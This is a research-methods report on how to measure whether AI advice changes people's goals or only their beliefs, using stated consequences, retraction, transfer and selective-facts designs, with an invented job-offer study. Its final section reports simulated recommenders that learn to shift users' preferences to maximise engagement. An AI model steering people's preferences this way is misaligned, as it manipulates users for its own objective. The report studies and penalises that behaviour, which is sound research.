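A single rating, such as agreement with a carbon tax on a scale from 0 to 100, is quick to collect and easy to compare across studies. But it measures an attitude, which combines the weights people give their goals with their beliefs. This is also true of moral ratings, although they seem to express only values. For example, someone who rates moving away from an elderly parent as wrong may change her answer when she learns that the parent has been hoping to move to the same city.

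Some studies don't even measure attitude change. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) separates experiments that measure actual persuasive impact from those that ask participants how persuasive a message seemed. Participants' ratings of a message can't show that it changed their attitudes, let alone their goals.

Real choices have the advantage that participants lose money if they answer insincerely. A participant who says she now cares more about others, but keeps her entire bonus when she could give some to charity, has given conflicting evidence. But a donation also depends on what she thinks the charity will do with the money, so it too reflects both her goals and her beliefs. Researchers can reduce the influence of beliefs by asking the participant to divide real money between herself and someone else, and telling her in advance what each division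 will result in. Real choices are best used to check a questionnaire rather than replace it.

### Beliefs, and how strongly people hold them

If the woman's decision changes but her value scores stay the same, her beliefs haven't necessarily changed, because the value questionnaire may have missed a change in how much weight she gives a value. Researchers need to measure her beliefs directly, before and after the advice, with questions such as "If you moved, what is the percentage chance that your partner would find a job within six months?" They should ask about every outcome the advice is likely to cover and add an open question for outcomes they didn't foresee. They should also ask her to rate how good or bad each outcome would be, since a job for her partner could be likely but do little for the relationship.

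A percentage measures belief better than a yes or no. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an experiment in which 304 adults in the United States rated factual claims and controversial opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI-generated response, and then rated them again. The responses gave either little or much supporting detail, in a hesitant, neutral or highly confident tone. On the factual claims, the AI response was always correct.

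Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from each answer, so that its sign shows which side a person takes and its size shows how strongly. They then computed two measures. A belief switch is a change of sign. The belief shift is

$$\text{shift} = a\,(x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}})$$

where *a* is 1 if the AI response supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose the response supports the statement. A participant who goes from 10 to 45 on the slider has shifted by 35 points without switching, while one who goes from 48 to 53 has switched with a shift of only 5. A study that recorded verdicts would count the second as persuaded and the first as unmoved. (The slider couldn't rest at 50, so undecided people had to pick a side, and some switches may mean very little.)

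Participants changed sides to match the AI response in 21.0% of cases. In another 28.7% they already agreed with it and became more sure, and in 9.0% they disagreed and became less sure. They moved toward the AI response without changing sides nearly twice as often as they changed sides to match it. In 22.1% of cases, neither their side nor how sure they were changed.

The effect of tone also depended on the measure. Compared with hesitant responses, neutral ones increased both shifts and switches, while highly confident ones increased shifts by 3.4 points but had no detectable effect on switches. Wu and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone can strengthen or weaken a conviction but is less likely to overturn it. That may be right, but an effect of the same underlying size is also harder to detect with a yes-or-no outcome than with a slider, because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information.

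In the remaining 19.3% of cases, participants moved away from the AI response, partly because they misread which side it was on in about one trial in ten. When Wu and colleagues reclassified the answers by the side participants thought the response was on, the figure fell to 12.2%. It is easy to ask people how they understood the advice, and without that question researchers can mistake a misunderstanding for resistance. Some of the other reversals may just be inconsistent use of the slider, but the study can't show how many because no group re-rated the statements without seeing a response.

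In this report's terms, the slider measured beliefs in the factual task and attitudes in the opinion task. People moved an average of 15.4 points in the factual task and 10.9 in the opinion task. Neither task measured means-end beliefs, which are beliefs about what an action would lead to, but the method carries over to them easily. It also carries over to goals, where recording only which goal came first would miss the same kind of movement.

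### When the measurement goes wrong

Asking people to give reasons for their values can change those values. In experiments by Maio and Olson (1998), which Russo and colleagues review, students listed reasons why self-transcendence values were or weren't important to them, while a comparison group listed reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. Russo and colleagues report that listing reasons for the values raised the importance students gave them. The proposed explanation is that people absorb widely shared values without having to defend them, so their ratings shift when they first examine the reasons. Laddering just before the advice is therefore a bad idea.

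A comparison group that answers the same questions doesn't fully solve this. A woman who has just rated her ambition may steer the conversation toward her career. To test for this, researchers can randomly choose half of each group to skip the first questionnaire. If the gap between advised and unadvised people is about the same with and without it, the questionnaire had little effect on the comparison. Seven of the 25 experiments in the review measured values only afterwards, which avoids the problem but usually requires more participants.

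People can also change how they use the scale. Before the conversation, the woman rates her career 5 out of 6. The AI system then tells her about people who have moved four times for promotions. A 5 now seems to describe them, so she gives herself a 4, though she would make the same decisions as before. Health researchers call this response shift, after finding that illness can change what patients mean by good health. They also use the term for changes in patients' priorities, but a study of goals is meant to detect those, so only the changed standard counts as an error here.

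One remedy is to ask her afterwards how important her career was to her that morning. If she says 4, only her standard for the rating has changed. If she says 5, the fall is more likely to be real. But people misremember, and some will adjust their memories to fit a belief that they have changed or stayed the same. Another remedy is to have participants rate the same few fictional people each time. If a participant's rating of the fictional careerist also drops from 5 to 4, she is using the scale differently. Wu and colleagues displayed each participant's first answer on the slider when she gave her second, which keeps her use of the scale consistent but may tempt her to stay close to her first answer. Trade-off tasks are less affected by shifts in how people use a scale, since $20,000 means much the same before and after.

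The third danger is that participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Noels and colleagues note this risk in designs where the same people go through several conditions and can compare them, so giving each person only one condition is safer. Researchers can also present the values questionnaire as a separate survey, mix in questions on other subjects and explain the real purpose afterwards, as Rahman and colleagues did. The comparison group needs a task that seems equally purposeful, because otherwise only the advised group will have a reason to guess what the study is testing.

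It helps to ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about. Dropping those who guessed correctly is risky, because the advice itself may have revealed the purpose, and the people left in the two groups would no longer be comparable. A better test is to tell some participants what result the researchers expect. If telling them barely changes their answers, guessing can't explain much of the difference between the groups.

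### How far deliberate attempts move values

Psychologists were trying to change people's values long before chatbots, and their results give a sense of how large a change is plausible. The experiments in Russo and colleagues' review that reported effect sizes generally had small to medium effects.

The most useful benchmark is an intervention that Arieli, Grant and Sagiv published in 2014. For half an hour, students read evidence that helping others is beneficial and more common than people think, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one such experience and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence is important. The comparison group did similar exercises about personality. The intervention increased students' self-transcendence values (*d* = 0.53). In a separate experiment, it also made students more likely to help (*d* = 0.64), which suggests that they weren't only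 giving the answers they thought were expected. In another, the change in values was still detectable after four weeks (*d* = 0.43).

These figures are rough. The first comes from 36 students, and a simple comparison of two groups of 18 with that result would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.2, though measuring people twice can narrow it. That experiment also used the portrait questionnaire beforehand and a different values survey afterwards, so subtracting one score from the other would not measure the change.

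Gentler methods have produced shifts of similar size. Teenagers who watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* gave more importance to universalism, or concern for all people and nature (*d* = 0.40), and less to conservation (*d* = 0.53). In a Japanese study, people imagined how they would feel if they fulfilled each of their values. Their importance ratings rose immediately, but after three months the increase remained for only three values. In the one experiment with very large effects, four people were confined in a sealed habitat for 180 days, which is too small a sample to establish much.

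The typical result probably overestimates the effect of most attempts to change values, because journals seldom publish failures and most participants were students. An experimenter who expects a *d* of 0.4 from AI advice needs about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 400 for a *d* of 0.2. If a ten-minute chat about a job offer appeared to change someone's values twice as much as half an hour of deliberate persuasion, the first thing to check would be whether the questionnaire measures values accurately.

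## Experiments that separate changed goals from changed beliefs

A questionnaire can show that the woman's priorities and beliefs both changed, but not how much either change alone would have influenced her. To measure that, researchers have to control what people believe or what they hear. They can do this in at least six ways.

An invented study helps explain three of them. Four thousand people imagine that they have received the woman's job offer. Half of them, chosen at random, discuss it with an AI system, and the other half discuss an unrelated subject with the same system. The system tells the advised group that employers in the new city have many vacancies in the partner's field, and it emphasizes what the job would do for their careers. Beforehand, 40% of each group would accept the offer. Afterwards, 55% of the advised group and 41% of the comparison group would, so the advice raised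 acceptance by 14 percentage points. How much of that increase came from new beliefs?

### Stating the consequences

In the ordinary version of the offer, participants have to guess what would happen to the partner. In a second version, the researcher can tell them that he would be out of work for six months and then find a job much like his present one. Everyone answers both versions, in random order. If the advice changed only what participants expected to happen to him, it should not affect their answers to the second version, where everyone has the same expectation.

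Suppose that 53% of the advised group and 48% of the comparison group would accept the second version. The effect has shrunk from 14 points to 5. So about 9 points depended on beliefs about the partner, and the other 5 suggest that advised people weigh the same consequences differently. With groups of this size, the 95% interval around the 5 runs from about 2 to 8. (The split would come out somewhat differently if he were out of work for two years, because a change in the weight on a harm makes more difference when the harm is large.)

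Economists already use stated consequences to find out what people want from a job. The jobs people actually hold are poor evidence of what they want, because employers choose too and jobs differ in ways that no dataset records. Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, therefore gave 247 students at New York University sixteen sets of three imaginary jobs. In half the sets, the jobs differed in salary, salary growth, weekly hours and whether part-time work was possible. In the other half, they differed in salary, the risk of being fired, bonus pay and the proportion of men among colleagues. Wiswall and Zafar told the students that the jobs were otherwise identical and asked for the percentage chance that they would take each one.

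On average, the students would give up 5.1% of their salary for the option of working part-time, and 2.8% to reduce the yearly risk of being fired by one percentage point. Women would give up 7.3% for the part-time option and men about 1%. Nobody advised these students, so the figures don't measure persuasion. A study of advice would measure how much salary people would give up before and after a conversation, and check whether those amounts changed more than in a comparison group.

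The method fails if participants don't believe what the researcher tells them. Wiswall and Zafar kept the jobs within each set fairly similar, because few students would believe that a job paying $50,000 and one paying $90,000 were otherwise the same. In the invented study, people who have just heard about the vacancies may doubt that the partner would need six months to find work. Asking them afterwards what they had assumed would reveal some of these doubts.

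Prices can also depend on what people believe about details the researcher didn't specify, as with the long commute in the trade-off task. Wiswall and Zafar point out that how much a student wants flexible hours could depend on how many children she will have, which she may not know.

Although these jobs were hypothetical, Wiswall and Zafar (2018) reported that the students' stated preferences were related to the jobs they held four years after graduation. This is good evidence that the answers reflected real preferences, but weaker evidence that a small change in the answers after a ten-minute conversation would reflect a real change in preferences.

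### Working out how far new facts should move a plan

An older experiment by the same economists suggests a way to estimate how much of a change in plans could be due to new beliefs. In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2011) asked 488 students how likely they were to graduate in each of several groups of subjects, and what they expected to earn at age 30 if they did. The students then read accurate figures on the earnings of American graduates and answered again. Many had been badly wrong, and on average they had overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31%.

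Before the students saw the figures, those who expected to earn more in a subject were much more likely to plan to study it. Students whose expected earnings in a subject, relative to the humanities, were 1% higher had relative odds of choosing it that were about 1.6% higher. But when the figures led a student to raise her own expectation by 1%, her odds rose by only about 0.15%. This second estimate isn't clearly different from zero, and leaving out the most extreme revisions raises it to 0.275%, still far below 1.6%. Wiswall and Zafar conclude that students who like a subject also tend to expect more money from it, so a comparison between students mixes the effect of expected earnings with the effect of liking the subject.

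A researcher's verdict on an adviser depends heavily on which of the two figures they use. Suppose an AI system leads students to expect 10% more from an economics degree, and their odds of choosing economics rise by 16%. Their new beliefs explain the whole change at a rate of 1.6, but less than a tenth of it at a rate of 0.15, in which case the rest may have come from new goals.

The researcher gives one group the plain facts and measures how far their plans move for each point of change in their beliefs. This rate should come from people who changed their minds, not from a comparison between people who already disagreed. The researcher then applies the rate to the people who talked to the AI system. If their plans moved further than the rate predicts from their change in beliefs, something else must have affected their plans too.

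Wiswall and Zafar assumed that students' tastes stayed the same for the few minutes between the two sets of answers, so they didn't need to account for new goals. That assumption is reasonable for a table of earnings, although they mention that reading about earnings might prime students to give money more weight. It isn't reasonable for a persuasive conversation, so the rate has to come from plain facts.

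They also took two precautions that a study of advice should copy. They had a separate group of students answer twice without seeing any figures, and those answers hardly changed, so inconsistent answering can't explain much of the result. The survey also covered a wide range of beliefs, including ability, working hours, the chance of marriage and a future spouse's earnings. But a student who learns that engineers are well paid may also infer that the work is stressful. If the survey doesn't ask about stress, her changed plan will look like a change in what she wants.

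### Varying facts and values separately

Researchers can also try to change beliefs and goals on purpose. In a crossed design, they randomly assign each participant to one of four conversations. The AI system gives facts in the first, appeals to a value in the second, does both in the third and does neither in the fourth. The facts might concern vacancies in the partner's field. For the appeal, the AI system might invite the participant to think about what sort of working life she would be proud of, without mentioning any consequences of the move.

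The woman's own figures from the weighted-sum model show what this design can measure. Her attitude to the move started at −1. New facts alone raised it to +1, new weights alone also raised it to +1, and both together raised it to 2.2. Besides the two separate effects, a researcher can calculate their interaction, which is how much the effect of the appeal depends on whether people also get the facts:

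$$\text{interaction} = (\text{both} - \text{facts only}) - (\text{appeal only} - \text{neither})$$

Here that is (2.2 − 1) − (1 − (−1)) = −0.8, which is the product term from the decomposition. Nobody can observe all four outcomes for one person, but a researcher can estimate the average of each by randomly assigning people to four groups.

If the appeal makes people more willing to accept the offer and changes the rate at which they trade salary against a partner's wishes, without changing their beliefs, it has probably changed their weights. However, appeals often include factual claims. Telling a participant that many people regret putting their careers second, for example, also makes a claim about how she will feel in twenty years. Facts can also work as appeals, since an adviser who reports only on promotions implies that promotions are what matters. The researcher should therefore measure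 both beliefs and weights in all four groups, because either kind of message could change both.

The facts must also be relevant enough to change anyone's mind. In the college experiment, a student who had underestimated average earnings by 1% raised the forecast of her own earnings by only 0.079% when she learned the truth. National averages about the partner's profession might have just as little effect. Sample size is also a problem, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

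*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shows how to vary the decision an AI adviser recommends independently of the value it appeals to. For each of eight dilemmas, the researchers had language models write four replies, one for each combination of two decisions and two values. In one dilemma, the user can't decide whether to go to her friend Maya's birthday party or stay in and prepare a presentation. One reply recommends the party because going shows she cares about Maya. Another recommends it because going will strengthen her own reputation. A third recommends staying in, on the grounds that caring for Maya also means not overextending herself.

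To check the replies, the researchers asked 42 people to identify the decision and the value in each one, without telling them the intended answers. They required at least 85% of these judgements to be correct. They also required about equal accuracy from people who shared the value and people who didn't, since otherwise a reply might be clear only to those who shared it.

The study measured which adviser people would rather ask, not whether their goals changed. The 121 participants filled in a values questionnaire once, before they saw any advice, and the researchers used the answers to work out which replies matched each participant's values. Each participant then compared three advisers side by side. To study changed goals with the same replies, a researcher would give each participant only one adviser and measure values again afterwards. The researcher would also have to vary the facts,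 because recommendations and reasons are different from information about what will happen.

### Giving everyone the same facts

In an information-matched comparison, both groups receive the same facts and only the emphasis differs. The researcher fixes a list of, say, twelve facts about the job and the city. One group gets them from an AI system that emphasizes the career. The other gets them as a plain list, or from an AI system that gives each fact equal space. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study then checks that both versions contain every fact on the list and no others.

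The invented study could include a third group of 2,000 people, who would get the AI system's facts as a plain list. If 49% of them then accepted the offer, compared with 55% of those who had the conversation and 41% of those who got neither, the facts would seem to account for 8 points of the increase and the emphasis in the conversation for the other 6.

A look at beliefs changes this a little. At the start, participants put the chance that the partner would find work within six months at 40% on average. After the conversation they put it at 65%, but after the plain list only at 61%. Although both groups had the same facts, the conversation made the good news about his prospects more convincing. In the first experiment, a rise of 25 points in this belief went with 9 points of acceptance. At that rate, the extra 4 points of belief would account for about 1.4 of the 6 points, which leaves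 4.6 for a change in weights. (Real results would seldom agree this neatly with the 5 points from the other method.)

Emphasis also conveys information. If a well-informed adviser keeps returning to their career, people may infer that the adviser thinks the move will turn out well. This gives them a new belief about the move, even though the listed facts are the same, and a question about the partner's prospects wouldn't detect it. It helps to ask participants how well they think the move would turn out overall and whether they thought the adviser was recommending it.

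Research on news coverage is the closest precedent. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local news stories that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a disruption of public order. Those who saw the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

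Nelson and colleagues also tested why the stories had an effect. The stories changed how important participants thought public order was, but not how readily ideas of free speech and public order came to mind. This helps distinguish wanting something more from merely thinking of it more, because stories that worked by reminding people of public order should have made the idea come to mind more easily. But the result concerns one judgement of one rally, and gives no evidence that anyone cared more about public order a month later.

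The related article *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* contrasts framing with persuasion that changes beliefs. The contrast is useful, but real messages often do both. Later framing research measured both what people believed and how important they considered each belief, and found that frames changed opinions through both. An experiment that compares messages with the same information but different emphasis therefore can't show that emphasis changed only the importance of people's beliefs unless it also measures what they believe.

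### Taking the facts back

Hume wrote that his longing for a fruit would end when he learned that it wasn't delicious. A retraction test applies this idea to advice. The researcher withdraws the facts in the advice, then measures both the belief and the preference again. A preference that rested on those facts should then disappear. If the belief returns to its old level but the preference doesn't, the person may now want something she didn't want before, even if a fact first led her to it.

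In the hypothetical study, the researcher now tells the advised group that the vacancies were in a different city. Because the city is imaginary, this doesn't deceive anyone about their real prospects.

| | Before | After the conversation | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner finds work, advised group | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| Chance that the partner finds work, comparison group | 40% | 40% | 40% |
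| Would accept the offer, advised group | 40% | 55% | 47% |
| Would accept the offer, comparison group | 40% | 41% | 41% |

Acceptance is still 6 points higher in the advised group than in the comparison group. New goals may not account for all 6 points, because a fifth of the change in belief remains. A fifth of the 9 points that depended on belief is 1.8, which leaves about 4 points that lingering belief about the partner does not explain.

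Political research gives good reason to expect such a remainder even when nobody's goals have changed. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept affecting people's attitudes after Thorson had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. She calls these lingering effects belief echoes.

Thorson's earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), reports that a false claim can still affect people's attitudes even when they fully believe the correction. She describes two ways this can happen. People may accept that a claim about a candidate is false but reason that if it was going around, other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true. Or the original claim may affect their feelings about the candidate more strongly than the correction does, a process that is largely unconscious.

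The first kind of echo is a lingering belief other than the one the researcher withdrew. A participant in the job study might accept that the vacancies were elsewhere but still have the impression that people tend to find work in the new city. If the researcher asked only about the vacancies, she would conclude that the belief had gone and the preference had stayed, and might wrongly report a changed goal. She also needs to ask about related beliefs, such as how lively the local economy is and how happy the partner would be there in general.

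The second kind is harder to classify. Someone left with a warm feeling about the new city has a changed attitude and perhaps no false belief. But it would be odd to say her goals have changed, because the feeling is about this city and wouldn't make an equally good job elsewhere more appealing. A simple check is to offer her that other job.

A retraction can also have effects of its own. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) studied false information that flattered political figures. In three experiments, discrediting the information hurt opinions of those figures instead of leaving a lingering benefit, which the researchers call a punishment effect. The vacancies were good news too, so people who learn that the news was wrong might turn against the move and end up less willing to accept than if they had never heard it. This backlash could hide a real change in goals by cancelling it out. Retracting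 bad news in one version of the study and good news in another would help show whether this is happening.

Participants who have already said they would take the job may also stick to that decision to be consistent. The researcher can test for this by waiting until after the retraction to ask a random half of participants for their decision.

### Trying a decision the facts have nothing to do with

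If advice has made the woman care more about her career, the change should also show in her other decisions. A transfer test measures the advice's effect on a decision that involves the same conflict of values but where the facts about the first decision don't apply. After discussing the job offer, for example, participants might decide whether to take on regular weekend work in their present job. Vacancies in another city don't affect that choice, so if advised people choose the weekend work more often than the comparison group, the facts about the city can't be the direct reason.

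The researcher should choose the second decision before the study and check that the facts are irrelevant to it. They can check this by giving a separate group the facts as a plain list and seeing whether their answers about weekend work change. The second decision should also appear in what looks like a different survey, ideally some weeks later, when participants remember the conversation less clearly.

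However, some beliefs apply to both decisions. If the AI system persuaded her that couples cope with disruption better than they expect, she might take the weekend work because she now thinks it will do less harm at home. Transfer to the second decision therefore rules out only beliefs specific to the first. To rule out a general belief like this one, the researcher has to ask about it directly or state the consequences in the second decision too.

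If the change doesn't transfer to other decisions, the result is even harder to interpret. Slovic's work suggests that people often construct their weights for the decision in front of them, so the woman may have come to give her career more weight only in this decision. Whether that counts as a changed goal depends partly on how "goal" is defined, but it is a narrower change than a new ordering of values.

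The effect may also be too small to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice, an experiment needs about 1,600 people per group. If only a third of the effect carries over to the second decision, it needs about 14,000 per group. Trade-off tasks and ratings need fewer people.

### Choosing which true facts to tell

Many of these designs assume that the researcher can list the facts the adviser supplied. But an AI system can give only true information and still steer people by leaving facts out. A selective-facts test would address this problem, and a researcher could build one as follows.

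She begins with a pool of, say, twenty true facts about the job and the city, ten for the move and ten against it. One group gets the ten favourable facts and another gets the ten unfavourable ones. A third group gets all twenty from the start, in random order. Everyone states their beliefs and says whether they would accept the job. The first two groups then get the ten facts they missed and a reminder of the ten they had, and everyone answers again.

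Suppose that at the first measurement 58% of the first group and 36% of the second would accept. After both groups have seen the whole pool, the figures are 50% and 45%, while the third group stays at 47%. Most of the 22-point gap came from missing information, since it shrank to 5 points when the groups received that information. The remaining 5 points would be a sign of changed weights if the two groups now held the same beliefs. If their beliefs still differed, that difference would be the first explanation to consider.

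Full disclosure doesn't guarantee that people will use everything they are told. They may skim the later facts or interpret them in light of what they heard first. People who realise that the adviser held something back may distrust it and overcorrect. The third group shows where people end up when nobody has steered them. As a further check, the researcher could have a different source provide the missing facts.

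This test suits real decisions better than retraction does, because the researcher never has to tell anyone something false and everyone leaves the study with more information than they had after the first conversation. It also comes closest to testing a complaint that users might reasonably make about an AI adviser, that they would have decided otherwise if they had known the rest of the information.

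A researcher might also vary how the AI system selects the ten facts. If it chooses them to suit each participant, people in the same group will hear different facts, and the researcher will need a record of every conversation to know what to disclose.

### Reading the results together

No single result below proves that someone's goals have changed, because each has at least one other explanation. The designs are most useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, an unmeasured belief about the new city could survive a retraction, but it shouldn't affect a decision about weekend work. Stated consequences are easy enough to include in almost any study. Only a second measurement some weeks later can rule out a temporary change of emphasis.

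| Result | Most likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice changes the choice, but has no effect once the consequences are stated | Changed means-end beliefs | The stated consequences distracted people from what the advice had emphasised |
| Advice still has an effect when the consequences are stated, but it has gone weeks later | Temporary change of emphasis | The later measurement had too few participants |
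| A value appeal changes the choice and also changes beliefs | Unclear, because the appeal carried information | Weights may have changed too, so measure them separately |
| Groups with the same facts choose differently, and their measured beliefs match | Changed weights, at least for now | People took the emphasis as a recommendation |
| After a retraction, belief and preference both go back | The preference rested on the facts | A backlash against the retraction cancelled out a real change in weights |
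| After a retraction, neither goes back | No verdict, because the retraction failed | People didn't notice it or didn't believe it |
| After a retraction, the belief goes back and the preference stays | Changed weights, possibly changed ends | Neighbouring beliefs, a lingering feeling about the option, or a wish to be consistent |
| Groups that heard different true facts agree once they have heard them all | The selection changed beliefs | Distrust of the adviser pushed people back |
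| Groups that heard different true facts still disagree, although their beliefs now match | Changed weights | Beliefs that nobody measured |
| The effect appears in an unrelated decision weeks later, with the consequences stated | Changed ends | A general belief that applies to both decisions |

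## Choosing what to compare AI advice with

In the invented study of the job offer, 55% of the people who discussed it with an AI system accepted. The acceptance rate was 14 percentage points lower among people who had chatted about something else and 6 points lower among people who had read the same facts as a plain list. An effect is always measured against a comparison that the researcher chooses, so neither figure is the only effect of the advice.

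This is also true of effects on goals. Suppose people with an offer like the woman's rate the importance of their careers from 0 to 10, discuss the offer with an AI system, and rate it again a month later. Their average rises from 5.0 to 5.6. Other people, assigned at random, do something else instead, and their averages move too:

| Comparison | Its change | Estimated effect of the AI advice | What the difference shows |
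|---|---|---|---|
| The advised people's own earlier ratings | Assumed to be 0 | +0.6 | How far people moved in a month, for any reason |
| No conversation | +0.1 | +0.5 | What AI advice adds to leaving people alone |
| A chat with the same AI system about travel | +0.2 | +0.4 | What discussing the offer adds to using an AI system at all |
| A fixed text about the offer | +0.4 | +0.2 | What a conversation adds to reading |
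| A web search | +0.5 | +0.1 | What AI advice adds to looking things up |
| A human adviser | +0.6 | 0 | Whether AI advice moves people further than a person would |

All six estimates are correct, but a company that wanted to reassure its users could quote the last row, and a critic could quote the first. The zero means that the AI system and the human adviser changed people's goals by the same amount, not that the AI system left them unchanged. Likewise, a small effect relative to a fixed text, the comparison Rahman and colleagues used, could mean that the conversation had little effect or that the text had a large one.

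The comparison has to match the claim. Anyone who claims that AI advice changes what people care about needs a group that got no advice. A careers service thinking of replacing its staff with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with its staff. Testing whether emphasis matters apart from facts requires a comparison group that gets the same facts with different emphasis.

Most of these comparisons also differ from AI advice in several ways at once. A human adviser may know the city, take an hour instead of ten minutes and remember the woman's last job. People who search the web choose their own pages, and many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results. The researcher should therefore record what each person reads.

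### A chatbot and a leaflet

A trial of vaccine advice shows how much can depend on this choice. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), or who weren't sure whether they had been. HPV is a cause of cervical and other cancers. One group got no message. Another read government health material for at least three minutes. Two more spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that was instructed to encourage vaccination, in either its default style or a shorter, chattier one. All the parents then rated how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year.

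Compared with no message, the default chatbot raised this intention by a *d* of 0.48. The government material raised it by 0.53. With only the first comparison, the researchers would have reported a medium-sized effect of AI advice, and with only the second, no advantage for AI at all. (The outcome was a plan. Parents who changed it presumably wanted healthy children all along.)

The time people spend with each source matters too. In an earlier American trial, a chatbot raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues think this difference in time may help explain why their result was less favourable. Even with the same three-minute minimum, their participants spent 69 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the reading material.

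A conversation also takes more effort, and people drop out. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents began the second survey but never rated their intention, compared with 11 in the no-message group and 9 in the reading group. If the parents who dropped out were the most reluctant, the remaining chatbot users would look more persuaded than they were. Sehgal and colleagues used statistics to estimate the missing answers and included everyone they had assigned to a group. This reduces the bias if the parents' other answers predict the missing ones well.

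### Comparing people by what was said

A researcher who has found an average effect may want to know which part of the advice caused it. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) explain why it is a mistake to look for the answer by comparing advised people whose conversations dwelt on careers with advised people whose conversations didn't.

They imagine an experiment in which a therapist and an internet troll are randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and has a fairly civil conversation. The troll insults it and the conversation escalates. Who they are partly determines what each of them experiences, and probably also affects how they answer the questions afterwards. Random assignment therefore shows the effect of being assigned to the rude chatbot, but without further assumptions it doesn't show the effect of rudeness.

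In the job-offer study, ambitious people will ask more about salary. They would have rated their careers highly whatever the AI system told them, so comparing them with other participants would exaggerate the effect of talking about careers. The researcher can instead randomise something she controls, such as the AI system's opening message or its instructions. Fresh and Shin study opening messages and instructions separately, because an instruction to emphasise careers produces a different conversation with each person. The same problem arises with human advisers, who also respond to the person they are advising.

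### No comparison is neutral

No row in the table is the natural comparison, not even the person's own earlier goals or no conversation at all. People's goals change without AI, for example when a friend falls ill, a colleague gets promoted or a child starts school. Background drift is the change that would have happened without the advice, such as the 0.1 in the second row. Using people's earlier ratings as the comparison assumes there was no drift, which is reasonable over ten minutes but much less so over a year.

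Drift can also hide part of an effect. If unadvised people's ratings had fallen by 0.2 over the month, the advice would have raised ratings by 0.8 compared with no advice, even though the advised group's ratings rose by only 0.6.

An adviser who wanted to leave the woman's priorities untouched would still have to choose what to mention. If twenty considerations bear on the move and a readable answer has room for five, there are 15,504 possible selections, each with 120 possible orders, and no obvious way to identify a neutral one. Giving both sides equal space makes a weak consideration look as serious as a strong one, and ranking considerations by importance depends on someone's view of what matters. A fixed text has the same problem, and the official material in the vaccine trial was meant to promote vaccination.

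The AI system could refuse to advise her, but that would also affect her. She might take the refusal as a sign that the decision is graver than she thought, ask her mother, or stick with her first inclination to turn the job down. A refusal probably favours the default outcome. Researchers could test this by including a group that asks for advice and gets a refusal, as distinct from a group that never asks.

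The choice of comparison matters for theory as well as for experiments. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define an AI system's influence on a person as any departure from how that person's preferences would have evolved if the system had always done nothing. They acknowledge that it can be hard to say in practice what doing nothing would be, and they advise particular caution about influence in those cases.

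### Judging a system by its departure from natural drift

Three of the same researchers had already proposed a way to apply such a definition. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers software that chooses which videos or posts to show people. Changing users' preferences can help a recommender maximise long-term engagement, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. The proposed method has three steps.

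Before releasing a new recommender, a designer first estimates how it would change users. The designer trains a model on company records of what people were shown and what they picked. The model estimates a user's current preferences from her past choices, and an assumed rule predicts her next choice from those preferences. To forecast the new recommender's effect, the designer simulates its next list and the user's pick, adds the pick to her history, and repeats.

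The designer then needs something to compare the forecast with. Carroll and colleagues call the preferences they trust "safe shifts", and they suggest two. One is the user's initial preferences, which they describe as a very crude choice because it flags every change. The other is the "natural" course her preferences would take if the recommender picked items at random. The distance between the forecast and the safe course is

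$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here *x* is the item the user picks at each step, *u* is her preferences at that step, and *u*<sup>safe</sup> is what her preferences would have been on the safe course. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone with those preferences. Suppose the woman picks ten articles about careers and values each at 7 points when she picks it. If she would have valued each at 3 with random recommendations, the distance is 40. If she would have valued each at 7 anyway, the distance is zero, even if her preferences have changed a lot.

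In the last step, the designer trains the recommender to score well against three sets of preferences at once: those the user develops while using it, those she had at the start, and those she would have developed without the recommender's influence. A recommender that makes her love what it shows her scores higher on the first set, but it scores lower on either of the others if she would have disliked the same content under those preferences.

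Carroll and colleagues tested all this on simulated users. These are the average scores of three recommenders that trained directly on those users:

| Recommender | By the preferences users ended up with | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

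Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving users toward one region of the range of preferences. On the natural course, users drifted the other way. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both reference courses. That closeness is expected, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same measures later used to judge it. The more useful finding is that the method still worked in the simulation when the recommender was trained using only a learned model of users.

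None of this shows how much a real recommender changes people's preferences, or how much those preferences would change without one. Carroll and colleagues made simulated users more predictable in two regions so that the recommender would benefit from changing their preferences, and they note that real settings may differ.

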